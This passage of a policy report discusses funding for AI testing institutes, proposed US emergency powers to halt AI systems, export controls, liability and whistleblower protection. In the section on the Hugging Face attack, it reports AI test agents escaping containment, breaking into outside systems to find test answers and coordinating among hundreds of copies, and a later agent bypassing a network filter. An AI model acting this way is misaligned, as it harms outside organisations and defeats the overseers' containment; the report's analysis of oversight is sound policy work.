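The British government is funding similar work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says that £100 million of this will pay for a new laboratory, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. Another £70 million will fund a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. The companies' offer gives the laboratory tools it might struggle to afford, but it may also make the laboratory dependent on companies whose models it has reason to study critically.

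### The capacity of the testing institutes

Congress gave the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, $55 million for AI research and measurement in the last budget, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI's share was $10 million. Almost everyone who has since proposed a figure thinks CAISI needs more.

| Source of the figure | Yearly budget for CAISI | Staff |
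|---|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million | – |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million | – |
| Administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | $28 million | – |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | 100 |
| IFP | At least $84 million | 184 |
| Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor | About $100 million | – |

The administration's figure comes from NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026), which puts current spending slightly higher, at $11 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for the full $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the unit would need.

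Egan and colleagues give the most detailed costing. They budget $34.2 million for 100 employees, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. Each employee costs $342,000 a year, based on a $190,000 salary plus benefits and overheads. In late 2025, OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work, so the unit might still lose candidates to the companies it tests.

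The unit also has leadership problems that money won't solve. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The acting director also runs NIST, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, and the October budget promised it an additional £120 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable reflect this difference, listing several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out, so the lists are an imperfect measure of its work.

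### Is preparedness worth having whatever the risk?

Supporters present preparedness as acceptable to people who disagree about AI's dangers. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) writes that preparing for incidents increases resilience "without directly burdening innovation". IFP selected its recommendations partly because they would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never became dangerous.

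The claim holds best for general defences. Fixing software flaws also protects against human hackers, and a system that detects engineered viruses can detect natural ones. The claim is weaker for spending that is useful only in an AI emergency. An $84 million testing unit breaks even on disaster prevention alone if it cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.084 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 1 in 1,200 a year would need another reason to fund the unit, such as the value of reliable tests to businesses that buy AI.

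Governments also have to choose between kinds of preparation. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes a proposal to cut CISA, whose playbooks are central to the White House plan, and NIST as a whole, while increasing CAISI's funding. Officials might also let a risk grow because they have a plan for responding to it. Such a plan is a poor substitute for prevention when no response can undo the harm, as when a dangerous model's weights are published.

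#### Unfamiliar failures

Plans tend to cover emergencies that officials can already imagine, and they go out of date. Egan and colleagues note that the government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years, although the threats had changed dramatically.

Even the organisation that suffers a failure may misunderstand it. After Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023, Microsoft published a mistaken explanation of how they got in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and in April 2024 blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. But the board's members worked part-time and could not compel companies to provide evidence. It completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

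Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. It could help officials revise their plans before a new kind of failure happens again, though it could not prevent the first one. In the meantime, officials can practise tasks useful in many emergencies, such as reaching a developer's engineers at night or running a hospital without its network.

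#### Better information and better decisions

Egan and colleagues cite the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks, which concluded that the government had the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks but had scattered it among agencies. Their working group is meant to keep officials from failing to use information they already have.

However, a working group cannot make political leaders listen. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the tests had little influence on the decision compared with rival advisers and business leaders who had access to the President.

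Tests have had a clearer effect on the companies. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the American and British institutes with finding weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. This cooperation depends on companies believing that officials will not use the results against them. Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because helping could expose it to liability and regulation.

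## Emergency powers to halt AI development or use

A response plan may require an AI company to switch off its agents, and the company may refuse. An emergency power is legal authority to order an immediate halt or restriction without the usual procedure. The law granting the power sets what triggers it, which official decides, what that official can order, how long the order lasts and who reviews it. For example, a law might let a minister suspend a model for 30 days after finding that it is about to cause mass deaths, provided a court approves the order within a week.

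In ordinary enforcement, an agency investigates after a company breaks a rule, hears the company's side and imposes a penalty, often months later. An emergency order can come before a hearing and can apply to a company that has broken no rule.

A company that pauses voluntarily chooses the trigger and can resume when it likes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and deployment as a usual part of companies' policies. Typically, a company promises to stop if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, but it can also rewrite that promise. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

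### What the plans and bills would allow

The Gladstone plan proposes the widest range of emergency orders. The government could suspend a developer's licence, order the developer to stop a particular activity or, at the extreme, impose a general moratorium. If thieves broke into one laboratory's network, for example, officials could suspend that laboratory's licence. A moratorium would make more sense if researchers found that a training method used everywhere taught models to deceive their operators. A company could sue if an order proved unjustified.

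According to TIME, the regulator could also raise its limit on training once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. These changes would be ordinary rule-making, although suddenly lowering the limit could stop as much work as an emergency order.

The UK committee report proposes a regulator with a "power to stop" training and services. According to the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would set limits on acceptable risk, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Setting them in advance would leave less to argue about in a crisis.

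The European Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn is closer to ordinary enforcement than to an emergency power. The Commission will usually evaluate the model first, and may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before fining it for refusing to comply. The EU's AI Act also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

#### Two American bills

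On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create emergency powers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which mainly covers transparency and audits, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce.

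| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing: 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct; resistance to shutdown; concealment from monitoring; loss of control | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
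| Possible orders | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown | Suspension or restriction of development, release or internal use |
| Duration | No expiry date | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing before the Secretary; federal district court once the order is final |
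| Maximum civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

DHS could act only after an incident, while the Commerce Secretary could act on a risk. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It must be a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same minimum harm as in California's SB 53. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A model with a real chance of helping someone build a biological weapon next year would already qualify, though a court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

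*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the bill would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a model, even a harmless one, but the Secretary could halt the model only after finding a catastrophic risk. However, the Secretary would need to show only that a large event was a risk, not that one had happened, and a loss of control could help prove that risk.

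The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold in one respect, because its definition of loss of control covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that started granting unauthorised refunds might meet that definition, and then only the requirement that DHS act proportionately would keep it from shutting the agent down.

The same bill might not cover new models. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If officials counted each model's revenue separately, a system released in 2026 would have none from 2025, so the bill would not cover it in its first year, when its dangers were least known. DHS could fix this when it updated the definitions, which the bill would require it to do within 90 days and then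 annually.

Fines alone might not make a company comply either. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, nearly three times the larger daily penalty. Both bills therefore also provide for court action, and the FRONTIER Act adds prison terms for wilful violations.

#### Related bills and their status

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it, so it contains no emergency power in the sense used here. On 16 September, the Senate blocked his attempt to fast-track the bill, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers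 pushing?* (2026), and that ban would not depend on an emergency.

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Bills that have not passed by January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

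Lieu's chances may improve after that, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and he joins the party's House leadership in January.

### What existing law allows

The US government has already forced a company to switch off its best models without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular activity. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. According to Fortune (2026), these included Anthropic's foreign employees.

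Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. American customers lost access for more than two weeks, although the order concerned foreigners. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That act lets the department privately require a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and it exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. Anthropic said the concern was a way to bypass its safeguards, which it considered minor and common to other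 companies' models.

Export controls stopped the service in this case only because Anthropic could not separate its users by citizenship. A company that could verify citizenship might have kept serving Americans. The controls also give officials no clear way to stop American staff from training a model in the United States.

Other laws reach different activities:

- The Defense Production Act lets a president put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might reserve a data centre for defence work and so displace a training run. An order that nobody may train a certain model fits the Act poorly, because its purpose is to get things produced.
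- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies after a president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. It could stop Americans from renting computing power to a foreign AI company or paying for its services. It could not easily reach an American company that trains a model at home for American customers.
- Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and existing law is not enough. They could ban an activity or seize equipment. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them.

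The economic powers act also exempts "informational materials". American judges blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020 partly on that ground, and a developer could try the same argument for published model weights.

British ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make a London data centre disconnect a model that was attacking hospitals. They would struggle to use it against a training run whose danger experts still disputed, because the emergency must be under way or about to occur. They also have no authority over servers in California. Ministers did not use the act's emergency powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

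### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Agents running on these models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's live systems, where they looked for the test's answers. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

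OpenAI's technical report and news accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
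| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 20 September | An agent in another training run gets past a network filter and contacts an outside chatbot |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a much broader pause |

No official could usefully have ordered OpenAI to stop during the attack, because OpenAI itself did not make the connection until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face could cut off access to its own systems without emergency powers. After 20 July, an order would have added little to the containment already under way, but it could have affected which work OpenAI paused and when it resumed, which the company decided alone.

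The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have helped against the attack that its sponsors cited as a reason to pass it. Tom's Hardware points out that the bill excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released one of the models. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. It would be simpler for the bill not to exclude tests that affect outsiders.

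The FRONTIER Act is a better fit because it covers internal use. The Commerce Secretary would still have had to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The known harm was far smaller, but hundreds of agents coordinated a break-in without instructions, which is evidence of what could happen to a hospital network. A provisional order served on 20 July could have lasted until 3 September.

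Export controls were the most practical option under existing American law. The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, which might have disrupted the whole company. But the letter would have restricted foreigners' access to the models, whereas the problem was a badly contained test.

#### What the companies' pauses achieved

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. This gave staff time to strengthen controls while no new agents went through the same training. OpenAI then began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and another agent escaped its network limits on 20 September. The August measures therefore did not solve the containment problem, although they may have made escapes rarer or less harmful.

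OpenAI went further in its September pause, saying it would stop all other training, testing and use that involved software tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributes the pause to the escape of 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

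After its own models broke into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November it said it would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to the Associated Press.

In each case, the company judged its own evidence and decided when the danger had passed.

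### Public weights and foreign servers

Suppose an American company publishes a model's weights, 10,000 people download them, and researchers then find that the model can plan attacks on power grids. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order the company to take the weights down and stop developing the model. The order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It would bind only the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so unconnected people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

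Even an order that applied to everyone would miss some copies. If officials deleted 99% of 10,000 downloaded copies, 100 would remain, and any one of them could be used to make more. Officials could still ask large cloud companies to stop running the model, which would make it harder for a criminal to run thousands of copies at once.

The United States can more easily stop a model running on servers abroad if the operator has something to lose in the United States. If an American company ran a dangerous model in Malaysia, the Secretary could order its headquarters to switch the model off, and staff in California could do so remotely. An American order would have little force against a Chinese company running the model in China. The United States could block payments, restrict chips and rented computing power, and bar Americans from using the service, but these measures would not shut the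 model down quickly.

A British or European order against a model in the United States would have the same limit. It could remove the service from the local market, but people elsewhere could still use the model, including to attack British or European computers. Only the American government or the company could shut the model down.

### The case for an emergency power

The first argument for emergency powers is that ordinary rulemaking is too slow. The attack on Hugging Face took three days, whereas an ordinary federal rule takes years. AI-assisted attacks are also becoming more frequent. Prime Minister Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK. He gave no totals, so the number of additional reports could be small.

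Two arguments for licensing also apply to emergency powers. Some harm is irreversible, and a company may hesitate to halt when it would bear the financial cost immediately but others would bear much of the harm. During the June dispute, Anthropic said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent statutory process, according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

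Supporters also argue that being able to shut AI systems down would help AI spread. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone plan who now heads The AI Policy Network, compared kill switches to the brakes that let cars go fast. The comparison supports a duty to build a switch more than it supports giving the government control of it, because drivers operate their own brakes.

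An emergency power works best while operators can still stop the AI system. Once they can't, an order to the developer is useless, and the government would have to act through data centres, power companies and networks. Neither House bill clearly covers such action.

### Objections and possible limits

#### Political abuse

An official with the power to halt a model could use it to punish a company for something else. The June order raised this suspicion because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled the company out, but the order's secrecy made this hard to test. Officials might also fail to use the power in a real emergency if they share the view of President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

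To limit abuse, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give reasons for every order, send it to Congress within three days and publish final orders. These orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A president who used export controls for that reason would be acting unlawfully, though one who gave a different reason might not be.

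The proposal's weak point is its limits on court review. Courts ordinarily could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. In the meantime, the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose would hold the hearing.

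The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to an appeals court much sooner, but its orders would have no expiry date. The safest design would combine this early court access with the other bill's automatic expiry. The halt could stay in force while the judges considered it, so that suing would not lift the halt on a dangerous model.

#### False alarms

Real emergencies are rare, so even careful officials will order some unnecessary halts. Suppose they review 100 alarming reports a year, one of which describes a model that would cause a catastrophe, and judge 95% of cases correctly. They will probably halt the dangerous model, but also about five harmless ones, so only about one halt in six will prevent a catastrophe.

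Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost. A model that earns $20 million a day would lose $900 million in a 45-day halt. The halt would break even if it lowered the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points, not counting customers' losses. A two-day halt would break even at 0.04 points. Officials can therefore justify a short halt on weak evidence, but should need stronger evidence to extend it.

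Compensating companies for mistaken halt orders would spread the cost of those mistakes. The Gladstone plan's right to sue would give companies a way to seek compensation, while neither House bill includes a compensation scheme. Payment would encourage companies to cooperate, but the prospect of a billion-dollar claim might make officials hesitate too long. A law could reduce that problem by basing claims on whether the order was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. The absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the order was mistaken, since the halt may have prevented one.

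#### Dependence on the service

Switching off a model can itself cause harm. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's bill, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses whose work would stop if the model were shut down.

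Restrictions also affect other countries. After the June restrictions, Britain's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that the country could lose access to AI "at the whim of its partners". Foreign governments have no vote on Washington's decisions and may get no notice of them.

Narrower orders would reduce the damage. DHS would have to consider slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a model had begun breaking into networks, for example, officials could cut off its internet access but let hospitals keep using it to read scans. Hospitals would still need a backup in case officials had to shut down the whole model.

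#### Flight abroad

A company that fears a halt could train its models in another country. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, because an order binds affiliates and successors, and US courts still have jurisdiction over managers who stay in the United States. A new foreign company with no American ties would be much harder to stop.

Moving abroad is slow and expensive, however, and the United States can refuse export licences for many of the chips the company would need. Foreign customers can leave more easily by switching to an open-weight model that no government can turn off, and frequent or unexplained halts would encourage them to switch. A rare order with published reasons and a 45-day limit gives companies and customers much less reason to leave than a permanent ban on training.

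## Liability, criminal penalties and protection for whistleblowers

A government can use an emergency order to stop a dangerous project, but a company makes most of its safety decisions long before anyone sees an emergency. Liability gives it a reason to make them carefully, because its owners or managers will suffer if the project does harm. Legislators can choose between several forms:

- Negligence: the developer pays if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and this caused the harm.
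- Strict liability: the developer pays for harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting.
- Criminal liability: the state prosecutes the company or its managers, who may go to prison. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness.
- Compulsory insurance: the developer may not operate until an insurer has agreed to pay claims against it up to a set amount.

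### How each rule changes a company's choice

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice what the company could pay. A safety measure costing $2 billion would halve the risk and so prevent $50 billion in expected harm, which makes it well worth buying from the public's point of view.

The company can't lose more than its $50 billion, so it sees a much smaller benefit.

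| Rule | Expected cost without the measure | Expected cost with the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Negligence | $0.5 billion | None | $0.5 billion |
| Strict liability with $500 billion of insurance | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The measure saves the company more than its $2 billion cost only under the insurance requirement. The insurer would have to pay up to $500 billion, so a fair premium is $5 billion at a 1% risk. Halving the risk cuts the premium by $2.5 billion. The measure pays for itself once the required cover reaches $400 billion, because 0.5% of $400 billion is $2 billion.

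Under a negligence rule, a company saves more by buying the safety measure than it would under strict liability alone, because it has then taken reasonable care and owes nothing if disaster strikes anyway. For the same reason, it has no incentive to do more than a court would expect. Strict liability gives companies a reason to take further precautions, and may also lead them to drop projects that are dangerous even when run well.

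Under strict liability, a company worth more than $400 billion would have reason to buy the measure even without insurance. The problem is therefore less severe for a large company such as Google than for a start-up, unless the large company moves the project into a subsidiary with few assets.

Criminal law can deter managers of a company that has no money left. It can also punish them for skipping a required measure even if no harm follows.

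### The Gladstone plan's proposals

Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to decide who is responsible for damage caused by AI, and how much blame each level of the supply chain should bear for accidents and weaponization. For example, if a criminal used a rented model to attack a hospital, a court might have to divide responsibility among the criminal, the developer and the cloud company.

The full plan would give developers a duty of care to prevent unintended harm, keep their AI systems from breaking into other people's systems, protect model weights and guard against unauthorised use. A developer that published its weights could hardly meet the last two requirements.

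The attack on Hugging Face shows what difference the duty might make. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that this decision or the containment was unreasonable. OpenAI could answer that testers have to switch off a model's refusals to measure its hacking ability. Under strict liability, the court would not need to decide whether OpenAI had acted reasonably.

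Hugging Face also could not simply hold OpenAI liable for the agents as if they were its employees. Employers are liable for torts (civil wrongs) that their staff commit at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an AI agent can commit a tort only if it has a legal duty to breach. Under current law it has none, so the victim must prove that the company itself was at fault. A statutory duty to prevent break-ins would make fault easier to prove.

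#### Oversight in exchange for protection

Under the full plan, a developer could volunteer for a stricter regulatory tier in exchange for protection from strict liability. This would let developers act on what they know about their own models. For example, if a model needed little computation but seemed unusually dangerous, its developer could accept oversight that the compute thresholds did not require.

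The bargain appeals least to companies with little to lose. If compliance cost $50 million, a start-up worth $20 million would be better off risking bankruptcy, no matter how dangerous its model was.

In comments on the draft California report (Weil, Arnold and Bullock, 2025), Weil and Arnold call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them. A developer might follow every rule in the stricter tier and still cause a disaster because the rules were inadequate. The plan's version is less risky than a complete safe harbour if victims can still sue for negligence.

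#### Felonies

The full plan would make some violations felonies, including defying an order to stop. TIME reported that publishing the weights of a powerful model might also lead to jail. Defying a direct order suits criminal law well because prosecutors can show that managers received the order and carried on, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

Breaking the conditions of a licence is harder to define as a crime. Filing a report late and leaving a copy of the weights unguarded might both break the conditions, but only the second is serious enough to justify prison. A vague offence could also discourage engineers from taking responsibility for safety, since they might be the ones prosecuted.

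### Liability in other plans and current law

The California report left out liability. Stein and Harris (2025) criticised this omission in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, arguing that a balanced approach has to let the public hold AI companies to account. SB 53, the law that followed the report, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, which is far too little to change the choice in the example. Victims can still sue under ordinary state law.

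British law puts most responsibility for AI systems on the organisations that use them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised this because upstream developers design and build the systems, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. A hospital that bought a faulty system, for example, might face patients' claims even though it could not have inspected how the developer trained the model.

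The UK committee report includes weak liability and redress among its ten gaps. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants ministers to clarify responsibility across supply chains, give individuals effective routes to redress, and ensure suitable criminal offences cover harmful misuse and activities that enable it. The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the duty of care in the Gladstone plan, which is more specific about break-ins and stolen weights. Prime Minister Burnham's four proposed safeguards, as listed by IBTimes UK, include neither liability nor whistleblower protection.

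The European Union abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The revised directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries and some other losses caused by defects, whether or not the victim proves fault. Victims must still prove a defect, although a court can presume one if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult.

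The US Congress has not settled the question of liability. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, relies on penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Negligence law is not specific to AI, so it would probably survive.

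### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

Weil and Arnold think that liability suits an uncertain technology. A regulator has to specify the necessary precautions in advance, whereas a court can wait to see what went wrong. The developer, which knows the system best, chooses how to avoid having to pay damages. Liability works well for harm that a company can pay for, such as the cost of repairing a hacked network, but catastrophes raise further problems.

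#### Damage beyond a company's means

Compulsory insurance is the most direct way to cover damages that a company could not afford to pay itself, but the Gladstone plan's account of gaps in the law does not mention it. Weil and Arnold describe insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it, because an insurer pays only what the policyholder owes.

An insurer could inspect a developer's security, charge more for risky projects and refuse to cover the worst. It could also correct for managers' optimism. If the managers in the example believed the risk was 0.01% instead of 1%, they would expect strict liability to cost them $5 million instead of $500 million. An insurer with its own money at stake might estimate a higher risk than they did.

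But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. They might also be unable to provide enough cover. American nuclear plants must carry insurance by law, and their own policies and an industry pool provide about $16 billion for each accident, which is also the limit of their liability. That is 4% of the $400 billion needed in the example. A smaller requirement would still help with smaller disasters and would keep out developers that no insurer trusts.

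#### Proof of causation

A victim normally has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose terrorists release a virus after consulting two AI models, several textbooks and a trained biologist. Each developer can argue that the terrorists would have succeeded without its model, and that the terrorists are to blame for the attack. If the terrorists ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no record of its output.

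The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability for developing the most advanced systems, arguing that reasonable care cannot eliminate risks nobody can anticipate. For some other harms, it proposes a rebuttable presumption of negligence, which would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Both rules help victims who lack access to the company's internal information. Neither would help identify which model terrorists had used in an attack, but records of the model's answers would.

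Harm from loss of control may be easier to trace to a developer than harm from weaponization. Investigators connected the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents, and no human criminal had misused them to cause the damage.

#### No court left to hear the case

Liability cannot deter anyone from letting an AI system kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. Insurance does not solve this problem, because insurers have no reason to charge for a risk if they would never receive the claim. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to a disaster that leaves courts and banks unable to function.

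One possible response is to make companies pay heavily for near misses, while courts can still enforce payment. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller harm reveals a risk of harm too large to compensate.

Suppose the project in the example also has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident through the same weakness, and the $2 billion measure would halve that chance too. Strict liability for the catastrophe already gives the company a $0.25 billion incentive to buy the measure. The measure lowers the chance of the accident by 5 percentage points, and 5% of $35 billion is $1.75 billion, so a court would have to charge the company $35 billion for the accident to supply the rest of the incentive, an amount the company could pay.

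An American court probably could not impose the award, because it would be 350 times the harm, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the company would pay $1 billion in total, which would make the measure worth only $50 million more to the company. Judges would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been.

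Some near misses cause no loss that a court can compensate. In the Medicare case, an agent opened files but did no known damage. A legislature can still punish such conduct through fines or criminal law. For the worst outcomes, liability can support but not replace rules that apply before the harm.

### What whistleblowers add

Liability rules and criminal penalties are hard to enforce if nobody outside an AI company knows what it is doing. An employee can reveal that managers chose easy safety tests, left a serious incident out of a report or ran a dangerous model internally. This evidence could also help a victim prove negligence.

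In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about confidentiality agreements. They said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

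Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee heard that contracts and the prospect of losing money still discourage staff from raising concerns, and it asked the government for protected channels for doing so.

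#### What the laws cover

The California report recommended whistleblower protections, and SB 53 enacted some. The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says he tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, so it can protect an official who tests AI models for the Commerce Department but not an engineer at the company that built them.

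| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Where they can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
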